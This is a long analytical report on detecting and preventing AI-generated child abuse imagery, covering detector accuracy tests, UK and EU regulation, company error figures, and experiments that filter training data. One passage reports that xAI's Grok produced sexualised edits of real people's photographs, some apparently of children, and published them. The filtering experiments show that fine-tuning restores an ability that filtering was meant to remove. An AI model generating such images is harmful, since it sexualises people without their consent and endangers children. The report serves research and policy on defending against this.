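The study measured how detectors perform over time when nobody updates them. Newer detectors can do better. Ali tested several on 2,000 pictures attributed to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which people had posted on X in the week after the model's release on 21 April 2026. For comparison, he used 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Because of query limits, he could run only 400 of the pictures through SynthID and the commercial detector Hive.

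Unlike the rest, Google DeepMind's SynthID is an invisible watermark that a generator adds to its pictures and matching software later looks for.

| Detector | Pictures tested | Generated images recognised | Photographs wrongly called synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open classifier based on the SigLIP2 image model | 4,000 | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| Open classifier combining two image models | 4,000 | 79.1% | 5.5% |
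| Community Forensics | 4,000 | 7.5% | 0.05% |
| Hive | 400 | 84.0% | 0% |
| SynthID | 400 | 18.0% | 0% |

SynthID's 18% detection rate mostly reflects when the pictures were posted. None of the 145 generated pictures posted before 25 April carried the watermark, but 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did, or 65%. OpenAI seems to have switched it on during the week, almost a month before announcing it. Some of the later pictures may have been made before the switch. A detected watermark is strong evidence that a picture is synthetic, but a missing one is very weak evidence that it isn't, because the generator's operator may not have added one.

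Hive had an advantage over the three open detectors, whose developers had finished training them before GPT-Image-2 came out. It named GPT-Image-2 as the likely source of 117 of the 168 pictures it caught, so its developer had evidently already included that generator in its training. The photographs may also have made the test too easy for every detector, since pictures from a 2010 camera differ from a 2026 generator's output in ways unrelated to whether they are real. Ali suggests repeating the test with newer photographs.

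The measured accuracy of Community Forensics has varied with who tested it. Its developers reported 89.2%, a later independent test found 75%, and on Ali's pictures it was right 53.7% of the time. The developers' figure may have been accurate for the pictures they used.

Combining detectors helped considerably. At least one of the five flagged 98% of the generated images, but at least one also flagged 28% of the photographs. When Ali required two detectors to agree, they caught 91.5% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 2% of the photographs. Requiring three removed the false positives but lowered the share of generated images caught to 69%. Combining detectors helps because they tend to make different mistakes, so it would help less if they had learned from the same data.

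### Finding victims and deciding what is illegal

If software could reliably pick out the wholly synthetic images, police could start with the photographs, which may show a child who is still in danger. Calling a photograph synthetic would be the more serious mistake, because it could delay the search for a real child. Suppose 25 of 1,000 suspected abuse images were AI-generated, which was about the highest possible share among the files that the IWF added to its hash list in 2025. The second open detector in Ali's test would recognise about 20 of them. It would also call about 54 of the 975 photographs synthetic, so nearly three quarters of its "synthetic" labels would be wrong.

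Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce the errors, but at a rate of 2%, about 20 photographs would still be wrongly set aside. It is therefore reasonable to use such a detector to suggest which pictures to examine first, but not to close a case on its result. The labels will become more reliable as the share of generated images grows, just as a CSAM classifier does better on a seized computer, where a larger share of the files is likely to be CSAM, than on a platform.

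Knowing whether a picture is AI-generated also does not settle whether it is legal. AI-generated CSAM is illegal in most countries, but the great majority of synthetic pictures are lawful. A platform therefore needs a CSAM classifier to choose which pictures reviewers should see, and can use a synthetic-image detector only to give investigators more information.

### Ofcom's advice on minimum standards

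Britain has tried to set accuracy standards for detection software. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice, which orders a specific service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. For CSEA, the order can cover private as well as public communications, and it can last up to 36 months. Before Ofcom can accredit any product, the government must publish minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom gave advice on these in May 2026, and the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

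Ofcom recommended an audit, in which developers submit evidence and assessors grade it. The draft standards attached to the advice contain 16 objectives under four principles:

- **Technical performance** covers test results, the quality of the datasets, whether results are reproducible, and checks against expert human judgement.
- **Fairness** covers bias between groups of people, the handling of data, and whether Ofcom and the companies using the software can understand its decisions.
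- **Robustness** covers security, performance over time and on different services, recovery from failures, and resistance to attack.
- **Maintainability** covers updates, quality assurance, data retention and customers' feedback.

Assessors score the answers to a set of questions under each objective. An answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or misleading. Assessors then add up the points and convert them to a percentage of the maximum. The pass mark is 80% for the objective on performance metrics, 40% for every other objective, and 60% for each principle. If the performance objective had four questions, a developer with three 5-point answers and one 1-point answer would score 16 out of 20 and just pass. With two of each, it would score 12 and fail.

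The overall score weights the first three principles at 30% each and maintainability at 10%. Its pass mark is also 60%, but this requirement has no effect because a weighted average of four scores that are all at least 60% can't be below 60%.

A developer must report the software's false positive rate, show that the software can detect the content, and use the results to judge whether it suits its intended setting. But the draft sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum recall. Because the marks mainly measure the quality of the evidence, both classifiers in the example of 10 million images could pass with good enough documentation, although one would produce a hundred times as many false flags. A fixed limit would be hard to choose because, as the same example shows, a tolerable rate depends on where a service uses the software.

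### Why Ofcom left out independent testing

In December 2024 Ofcom consulted on a possible second stage, in which Ofcom or an outside assessor would independently test the performance of products that had passed the audit, using the same data for all products of one type. In 2026 it advised against this stage, partly because of the cost to itself and to developers, and because it feared the extra expense and complexity would deter applicants, who take part voluntarily.

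PUBLIC had estimated the costs of the scheme both ways:

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Much of the difference comes from the need for a secure testing environment and lawful access to illegal images. PUBLIC's study also acknowledged that the money would buy independent evidence of how products perform.

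Several respondents had wanted something closer to a common test. The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against serious and organised crime, asked for test datasets with a stated ratio of lawful to illegal content. It wanted any independent tests to cover real, synthetic and partly synthetic images, as well as images whose origin nobody can determine. It thought that testing every product on the same data, including real CSAM, could build trust, but asked who would lawfully supply, check and store that data. Videntifier, a supplier of hash-matching tools, suggested a standard database for testing such tools. X wanted continuous evaluation of the software's performance on its own platform.

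Ofcom replied that developers need not all use the same datasets or any fixed ratio, though it agreed that a test set would ideally reflect real use, where most content is benign. It also argued that if it required developers to run their own tests on a named dataset, it could not easily tell whether they had done so honestly or had used processing that improved the results. This is a good objection to tests that developers run themselves, and one of the better arguments for the independent testing that Ofcom declined to recommend.

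Among the other respondents, Google pointed out that figures for British users alone would be hard to supply, and Ofcom said it would accept other figures. The IWF and the children's charity NSPCC hoped accreditation would become a recognised mark of quality. Ofcom rejected that reading, because accreditation means only that Ofcom could consider requiring the product. Civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, asked for a human rights assessment as part of accreditation. Ofcom prefers to weigh users' rights when it considers a notice to a particular service, because it won't know until then where the software would run and on what content.

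Before issuing a notice, Ofcom will consider whether it needs independent tests of the product's compatibility with the service, and it expects to take the false positive rate into account. Such a test could use the service's own mixture of content, which an accreditation test could only imitate. But it would come late and cover only one product on one service, so other companies could not use it to compare classifiers. Ofcom also said that suitable technology may not exist yet, and that it did not yet need to reach a view on this.

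## Detection in live services: results, errors and rules

Companies were using detection software on their services long before Britain set accuracy standards for it. In the European Union, companies that voluntarily scan private messages for CSAM must report on the scanning every year. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the figures that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo submitted for 2023 and 2024. These figures describe hash matching fairly well but classifiers poorly.

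### What five companies found

| Company | Found in the EU, 2023 | Found in the EU, 2024 | Error figure, 2023 and 2024 | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,558 items | 1,824 items | 1.14%, 0.54% | A hash match that a reviewer rejected |
| LinkedIn | 2 images | 1 image | 0%, 0% | An account restriction reversed on appeal |
| Meta | 3.6 million items | 1.5 million items | 0.32%, 0.12% | An item restored after an appeal |
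| Microsoft | over 9,000 items | over 5,800 items | none given | |
| Yubo | 7,720 accounts | 4,484 cases | 20%, 13% | A flag on which moderators took no action |

The companies' error figures can't be compared because each company chose its own definition. Google's figures are the most informative about hash matching. Its reviewers confirmed 98.9% of matches and rejected 18 items in 2023, and confirmed 99.5% and rejected 10 in 2024.

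Accidental resemblance probably explains few of those rejections. The European Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one picture in 50 billion. At that rate, Google would have had to check about 900 billion files to produce 18 false matches. Google may have used other matching tools with higher error rates, but the software may have correctly recognised listed images that the reviewers did not consider illegal.

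Only Google and Yubo reported using classifiers to look for new material, and Google's error figures cover only its hash matching. In 2023 Yubo suspended 2 accounts for sharing known CSAM, 938 for sharing new CSAM and 6,780 for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child. Hash matching alone would have missed nearly all the accounts suspended for sharing CSAM. Yubo does not say how many of the new images were AI-generated, and its error figures combine new CSAM with grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes), so the error rate for images alone is unknown.

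In 2024, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified over 26,000 as CSAM, or 2.7 per million. The true share must be higher, since this counts only what Microsoft detected.

The Commission repeats Thorn's claim that a classifier can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The two figures are consistent only if about one file in ten is illegal. If a classifier with that false positive rate and 90% recall searched Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, it would flag about 9.6 million lawful files, and only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

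Checking those files at half a minute each would take about 80,000 hours, or a year's work for about 45 people. Microsoft could afford that, but its staff would be looking at millions of lawful files from people's private communications, which is a stronger objection than the cost.

### Appeals, and the figures companies withhold

Meta's low error figure depends heavily on who appeals, because Meta divides the items it restored by all the items it acted on, which treats every decision that nobody appealed as correct. In 2023 users appealed Meta's action on about 254,500 items, and Meta restored about 11,600 of them, or 4.6%. In 2024 it restored 1,800 of 76,900 appealed items, or 2.3%.

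The figure of 11,600 errors by Meta in 2023 is probably too low, because some people who were wrongly flagged will not have appealed. If the other decisions that year had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, Meta would have made about 164,000 errors. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

Google restored 10 accounts after 297 appeals in 2023, and 19 after 216 appeals in 2024. Yubo restored about 50 after 1,159 appeals in 2023, and none after 31 appeals in 2024. A rejected appeal is weak evidence that the original decision was right, because the company judges appeals against its own decisions. The companies reported no case of a user complaining to a court.

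None of the five providers gave separate error rates for hash matching and classifiers, although EU law requires them. Only LinkedIn and Microsoft disclosed how much content they had searched. The figures also don't show recall, the share of illegal images that a search detects. LinkedIn found three illegal images among about 46 million in two years, which could mean either that its service contained very few or that its search missed many.

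A company could fill some of these gaps without handling any more illegal material, because it already knows how many flags its classifier raised, how many of those its reviewers rejected and how many it reversed on appeal. Recall is harder to measure, because someone would have to examine a sample of files that the software had not flagged. In a random sample from a service like Microsoft's, a reviewer would have to look at hundreds of thousands of lawful files to find one illegal file.

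### A father's photographs for a doctor

Kashmir Hill documented a wrongful accusation in The New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. Two days later Google disabled his account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number.

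Google also reported him. San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark appealed to Google again with the police report, but Google refused to restore the account.

Google's classifier had flagged the photographs, which were new and so could not have been on a hash list. Human reviewers did not correct the mistake. Google's head of child safety operations told Hill that they had not seen a rash or redness in the pictures. The family's messages to the doctor contained the innocent explanation, which would not necessarily have been clear from the images alone.

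The case also shows a weakness in error figures based on human review. A company that counts an error only when a reviewer rejects a flag would count this flag as correct. A better measure would include what the police eventually concluded, but companies often don't learn this, and Google did not change its decision after learning it.

This case shows that a single mistake can do a lot of damage when a company closes an entire account, but not how often such mistakes happen. Without changing its classifier, a company could reduce the damage by asking the user for an explanation where this would not endanger a child or warn an offender, letting them retrieve unrelated files, and reconsidering the closure once the police have closed their investigation.

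### Screening inside hosted image generators

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can screen prompts, photographs that users upload for editing, and finished pictures. Checking only the prompt is not enough, because a generator can add sexual content that nobody requested, as the audit of Pick-a-Pic found.

The operator can set a much lower threshold for blocking a picture than for reporting a user, because wrongly blocking a picture of a young-looking adult annoys a customer, while wrongly reporting it may start a police investigation. The operator can therefore reasonably refuse many lawful requests in this area and send only the more serious requests to a reviewer.

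Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, is an example of such limits being too loose. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs that other people had posted so that women, and in some cases children, appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok published many of the results in public replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The second estimate is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. The group also counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, so many of the 23,000 may not have met the legal definition of CSAM. The IWF said in January that its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

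A CSAM classifier might not have prevented most of this, because a picture of a child in a bikini may be lawful. xAI needed a broader rule against sexualising photographs of real people. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterwards reported that it still often produced sexualised pictures of adults, even when they told it the person had not consented.

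Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had assessed the risks to British users and protected them from illegal content. Two weeks later, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland began inquiries in February. These investigations concern X's precautions, so the regulators don't have to prove that every disputed picture was illegal.

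X could at least change the rules for all its users at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. Prompt filters and output classifiers are separate programs that run alongside the generator, so whoever runs a downloaded model decides which of them to use, and only protection built into the weights comes with the download.

### Ofcom's decisions of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom decided to extend its Codes of Practice, which set out how companies can meet their duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM. It also extends hash matching to more services and makes clear that pornography sites with user-uploaded content should use it.

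According to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, the measure on new material applies only to content that users share publicly on large platforms. Ofcom said it has no power under the Act to regulate devices, so the codes do not require software that checks pictures on people's phones. If Parliament approves the measures, they will take effect in February 2027.

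Ofcom had proposed similar rules for detecting fraud but dropped them because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting CSAM images. This is consistent with its statement in May that suitable technology for a Technology Notice might not exist. Unlike the codes, which cover public posts, a notice can cover private messages and requires a company to use accredited software. Martin reports that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool by mid-November.

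Restricting the search to public posts avoids the worst privacy problem, since nobody has to open private messages to check a flag, but it doesn't prevent false accusations. The codes also recommend banning users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content, which makes wrong decisions more harmful. There are exceptions for victims, and possibly for people who promptly report images they did not want to receive. Someone like Mark would instead need a reviewer who can consider why a picture was taken.

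Ofcom's approach to encrypted group chats lets a platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms that British police have identified, without reading the messages. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The approach could help a platform close groups that advertise abuse imagery, but it won't detect a new image inside a group with an innocent name.

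Companies can't avoid the measures just because they would be expensive or require a redesign, but the measures do not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on automated detection of a broader range of harms.

### The EU rule on scanning messages

In the EU, the dispute is about private messages, whose confidentiality is protected by EU law. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception (a derogation) so that messaging and webmail companies could keep looking for CSAM voluntarily. The exception expired on 3 April 2026, after talks on extending it failed in March.

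Searching for new images was one of the points in dispute. A March 2026 update to Tsai's (2025) *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* quotes Patrick Breyer, a privacy campaigner and former MEP, as reporting that the European Parliament had rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote. The Parliament had also objected to scanning without judicial review. By July, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*, it accepted that court approval would be hard to impose in such cases and asked only that encrypted communications be excluded.

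EU governments accepted the Parliament's amendments on 23 July. The restored exception runs until 3 April 2028 and does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In its statement *immediate child protection online is essential but epp continues fighting*, the Parliament's centre-right EPP Group claims that the lapse legally barred EU platforms from voluntarily flagging CSAM. That claim is too broad, because the exception concerned messaging and email rather than public posts.

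Negotiators are still working on a permanent law. Their sixth round of political talks, at the end of September, ended without agreement on private chats, as Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reported. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) sets out the positions in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November:

| Who | What companies could look for | Conditions |
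|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Known material, new material and grooming | Voluntary, without a named suspect |
| Several other governments | Known and new material | Voluntary, without a named suspect |
| Some governments | Known material only | Voluntary, without a named suspect |
| The European Parliament | Known material only | Specific users, with approval in advance |

The governments' ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and the next negotiating session is due on 8 December. If that session fails, the temporary exception stays in force until April 2028.

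Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent law, but that exclusion is in doubt again. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, to remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to check messages on users' devices before encrypting them.

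### The case for wider detection

The IWF welcomed Ofcom's measures. Its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, said in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) that hash matching is tried and trusted. She said it is "a lifeline" for victims to know that more platforms can stop the sharing of their abuse, and she was pleased that services would also have to act against unknown material. In the EU, a coalition of child rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming.

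The figures support Swirsky on hash matching, since Google's reviewers confirmed about 99% of matches. They also give some support to searching for new material, mainly through Yubo's 938 accounts. But Yubo is fairly small and has an unusual group of users, so a larger company would need to publish the same breakdown to show whether the pattern is common.

It is much harder to show how many children such searches protect. The European Commission says authorities identified thousands of children in the reporting period. Germany alone counted 19,344 in 2024, but its figure includes cases unrelated to the internet. Austria counted only children whom police identified through NCMEC reports. It received 18,276 reports that year and counted six such children.

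Austria's figure doesn't prove that the other reports were useless, because many reports concern old pictures of children in other countries, and removing those pictures still helps the people in them. A report can also be accurate without leading to a case. Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, but several reports can concern the same person. Sweden also noted that some reports describe conduct that is not a crime under its law.

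### The case against scanning private messages

Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. A year earlier, he had called voluntary scanning warrantless and "error-prone" (Euronews, 2025). The president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, argues that a company's choice to search voluntarily doesn't make a search without suspicion lawful. He wants a judge to approve each search, which should cover only named suspects and known material and protect lawyers' communications.

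On these figures, the critics' term "error-prone" describes hash matching poorly and classifiers somewhat better. Yubo's moderators took no action on about one in eight flags in 2024. Their review should prevent most false reports, but it requires a moderator to look at what innocent users have sent. Mark's case shows that reviewers also miss some mistakes.

Von Raumer's objection doesn't depend on error rates. Even perfect software would examine billions of files from people nobody suspects, and whether that is acceptable is a legal and moral question. In its evaluation, the Commission found the data insufficient for a definitive answer on proportionality, but saw no indication that the exception was disproportionate. The second finding is weak support for scanning, because the companies and governments had failed to supply much of the evidence that could have shown a problem.

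Requiring a suspect would prevent most unnecessary searches, but it would also make offenders considerably harder to find. Companies often give police the first indication that somebody is sharing abuse imagery, and a judge can't authorise a search of an account that nobody has noticed. Police would still find suspects through reports from the public, undercover work and seized devices. Nobody has published figures on, for example, how many of the people Yubo suspended were already known to the police.

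Encryption may matter more than the choice between these rules. NCMEC's reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose from 326,000 to 394,000. NCMEC attributes the overall fall partly to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning for abuse imagery. Supporters of scanning on devices see it as the only way to restore detection on encrypted services. Security researchers object that it would defeat the purpose of encryption for all users, the great majority of whom send nothing illegal.

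A law that permits searches only for known material would stop messaging companies, even on unencrypted services, from using classifiers to find AI-generated images that no hotline has listed.

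## Experiments that filter the training data

Filtering the training data is an attempt to prevent a generator from being able to make abuse imagery, whereas detection works only on images that already exist.

The case for filtering is that a model should lack an ability it never learned. Most other safeguards suppress an ability after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a paper on language models, points out that the ability then remains in the underlying model, and a user may be able to restore it. The paper therefore favours choosing the data so that the ability never forms, which is especially attractive for open-weight models.

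Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, trained image generators on data from which software had removed most pictures of children. They then tried to generate a picture of a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for CSAM, and succeeded within twelve attempts.

### Why removing CSAM is not enough

A developer who removes all CSAM from the training corpus still has to deal with concept fusion, a model's ability to combine things it learned separately. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this by training small image generators on pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They used 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and up to 4,000 pictures of people with glasses and other hair colours. No training picture showed a blonde person with glasses, but the models could still generate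 one.

How often they did so depended heavily on the number of glasses pictures. About 0.1% of the model's output combined blonde hair and glasses with 750 of these pictures, compared with 1.5% with 1,000. This sharp jump is encouraging because it suggests a developer might only have to remove enough pictures of a concept to get below the threshold, rather than all of them.

A second test, with black hair, was much less encouraging. The researchers steered the model towards both features instead of measuring how often it combined them by default. With 250 glasses pictures in the training data, 27% of the output combined the two features. With only 64, less than 2% of the training data, 9% still did. The tests used different hair colours, so the results are not strictly comparable, but steering probably explains most of the difference. The second test is also more relevant, since a person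 who wants to misuse a model will try to steer it. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may work, but only if it meets a high standard.

### The recommendation to separate children from adult content

Thorn accepts that removing CSAM is not enough. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), published with the non-profit All Tech Is Human, it recommends that developers of open models also keep pictures, videos and recordings of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Thorn asks only for "best efforts", but it gives the measure the higher of its two impact grades, "a game-changing intervention". It also warns that excessive cleaning could reduce a model's other abilities.

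Eleven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, have publicly committed to Thorn's principles. These are looser than the recommendation because they call for developers to address the risk of having depictions of children and adult sexual content in the same dataset, but don't require them to remove either.

Progress on this point seems to have been slow. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, reports that leading companies had filtered several training datasets for CSAM, but that more companies needed a way to deal with combined concepts. Thorn relied partly on the companies' own accounts and did not verify them.

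According to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. A developer can follow the recommendation by removing either the adult content or the pictures of children. Either would also remove the CSAM, which belongs to both categories. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove the pictures of children, because "a person under 18" is a clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct". Their method, which they call concept filtering, removes every picture of a chosen concept before training. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the other option, a model trained on pictures of children but no sexual content.

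### Finding the children in a dataset

A developer has to find pictures of children before removing them, and web-scale datasets are too big to check by hand. At five seconds a picture, checking two billion pictures would take about 1,600 people a year of full-time work.

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in pictures. Some estimated the age of each face, some searched the caption for words such as "toddler", and some used a general model to judge whether the picture showed a child. They also combined methods, counting a picture as showing a child if either method flagged it. They defined a child broadly, to include drawings, sculptures and pictures of only part of a body.

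They tested the methods on samples from two public datasets that people had labelled by hand. The first sample was 10,000 pictures from CC3M, a dataset of web pictures with carefully cleaned captions. All 10,000 showed people, and 1,675 showed children. The second was 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, which consists of web pictures with a visible face, and 237 of these showed children. The best method of each type did as follows:

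| Sample | What the method used | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Checking captions helps because they sometimes mention a child whom the software has missed in the picture, but it also causes many of the false alarms. For example, a search for the letters "brat" flags every caption containing the word "celebration".

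Another research group had reported finding 99% of child images. According to Creţu and colleagues, that test was easier because the group used only pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family" and did not count drawings of children.

A filter with 94% recall still leaves many pictures in a large dataset. If 5% of two billion images show children, there are 100 million images of children, and the filter misses 6 million of them. To leave only 10,000, it would have to find 99.99%.

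Time and money are also obstacles. The best method for LAION-Face relied on commercial services, and Creţu and colleagues estimated that running it on the whole dataset would take 11,920 days and cost about $23,400. They instead used the best method for CC3M on both datasets. On LAION-Face, this still took nine days on eight powerful graphics processors, and it found only 87.3% of the child images in the test sample. The sample had only 237 child images, so that percentage could be off by about four points in either direction.

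The filter removed 27% of each dataset. The researchers estimate that it left about 9,800 of roughly 160,000 child images in CC3M and about 519,000 of roughly 4.1 million in LAION-Face. Most of the images it removed were false positives. About three quarters of those removed from CC3M and three fifths of those removed from LAION-Face showed no child.

### Measuring how hard a picture is to get

To judge whether filtering works, Creţu and colleagues needed a definition of success. They borrowed one from cryptography, where researchers often describe security as a game that an attacker tries to win. Each round of their game has four steps:

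1. The attacker may change the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, or leave it as it is.
2. The attacker chooses a prompt and the random noise from which the picture will start.
3. The model produces a picture.
4. A judge decides whether the picture shows what the attacker wanted. If it does, the attacker wins.

The judge can also apply further conditions, for example that the picture must look like a photograph or resemble a particular person.

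One win is not very informative, because almost any model may produce a given picture eventually. The researchers therefore asked how many attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

The researchers measure difficulty as the smallest number of attempts, *n*, that gives a chosen probability of at least one success, which they set at 95%. If one attempt in four succeeds, *n* is 11. When the success rate *r* is small, *n* is close to 3/*r*, so a rate of one in a thousand means about 3,000 attempts. For the two results on blonde hair and glasses, *n* is about 3,000 with 750 glasses pictures and about 200 with 1,000.

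A developer could turn this into a safety target. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example of how long an attack should take. If each attempt took ten seconds, an attacker could make about 63 million attempts in that time, so *r* would have to be below about one in 21 million. For an open-weight model, the developer would also have to ensure that nobody could restore the missing ability much faster than by training a new model.

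### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues trained one model on each full dataset and one on each filtered dataset. They used the design of the early Stable Diffusion models and kept everything except the training data the same, including the random starting values. As is usual, they trained only the part of the model that produces the picture. The part that interprets prompts was ready-made, and nobody had filtered its training data.

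They then tried to get pictures of a child wearing glasses. Paid raters who did not know the purpose of the study rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each picture showed a child with glasses. They also estimated the child's age. An attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

The researchers tried two prompting methods on the filtered models. They also tested the filtered models after fine-tuning them on ordinary pictures of children.

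| Model | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Average apparent age, CC3M | Average apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, first prompting method | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, second prompting method | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | 1 more than baseline | same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

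With the first prompting method, filtering lowered the raters' confidence by more than two points on the seven-point scale. But needing 12 attempts means that more than one in five succeeded, a rate far above one in 21 million.

The children in the pictures also looked older. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, Creţu and colleagues estimated the age gap at more than six years for both datasets and both prompting methods. This is probably because the filter mostly missed older teenagers, or because the models drew on what they had learned from images of adults. The researchers did not test either explanation.

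The age shift makes the count of successes less certain, because some of them may have been borderline cases that another rater would have called adults. A sexual image of a 15-year-old is still legally CSAM, however, so the shift does not remove the legal problem for a developer.

Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well for commercial models, which learn from far more data. They point out that the model trained on LAION-Face, the larger dataset, needed fewer attempts than the one trained on CC3M. This is weak evidence, because the datasets differed in other ways. LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and the filter missed about twice as large a share of its child images as of those in CC3M.

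It is also unclear whether the number of remaining images of children matters more than their share of the data. In the example of two billion images, the 6 million that the filter misses would be about 0.3% of what is left, compared with about 0.6% in the filtered CC3M. The larger dataset would therefore contain far more images of children, but in a smaller proportion. Testing which matters more would require training several models that differ only in the number of images of children left in their training data.

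For a closed model, even a modest increase in the number of attempts a user needs might be useful when combined with other safeguards. Suppose a company's other checks detect half of all attempts, independently of one another. A user who makes three attempts then has a one in eight chance of going undetected, and a user who makes 12 has a chance of about one in 4,000. Creţu and colleagues did not test such combinations, which they list as a question for further research. They also warn that small obstacles may not deter people who are willing to break the law.

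### What fine-tuning restores

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the protection. The filtered CC3M model then needed one more attempt than the unfiltered one, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The age gap shrank to 2.6 years for CC3M and 3.3 years for LAION-Face.

Filtering did even less against fine-tuning a model on images of one particular child. With ethical precautions, the researchers tested this on three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected, so the models could not have already learned their appearance. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered data did not differ significantly in whether the pictures showed a child with glasses or whether the child was recognisable. The test was small, and the five raters came from the research team's own circle. The result is still plausible, because the fine-tuning itself supplies the child's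 appearance.

A better filter would not necessarily solve this problem. Creţu and colleagues could not remove every image of children from a dataset, so they looked for a concept that an existing model could not have seen. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, and Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model trained before then. No prompt they tried produced a picture of Sprigatito. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts produced a picture of Sprigatito wearing glasses.

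The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled. The model needed more fine-tuning but then succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

The first half of the Sprigatito test supports filtering, because the model could not draw the character until it was trained to. A closed model with a perfect filter might therefore be much safer than the filtered models in the main experiment. But children resemble adults far more closely than Sprigatito resembles anything else, so a model trained without any images of children might still come close to drawing a child.

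Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. "None" is a fair description of the practical effect, though slightly too strong for their own figures, in which an age gap remains. The results don't support Thorn's description of the measure as game-changing, at least when developers use current software to remove images of children.

### Damage to harmless pictures

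A model trained without pictures of children learns less about whatever else those pictures show. To measure this effect, Creţu and colleagues used each model to generate 50 pictures of a playground, 50 of a woman and 50 of a mother.

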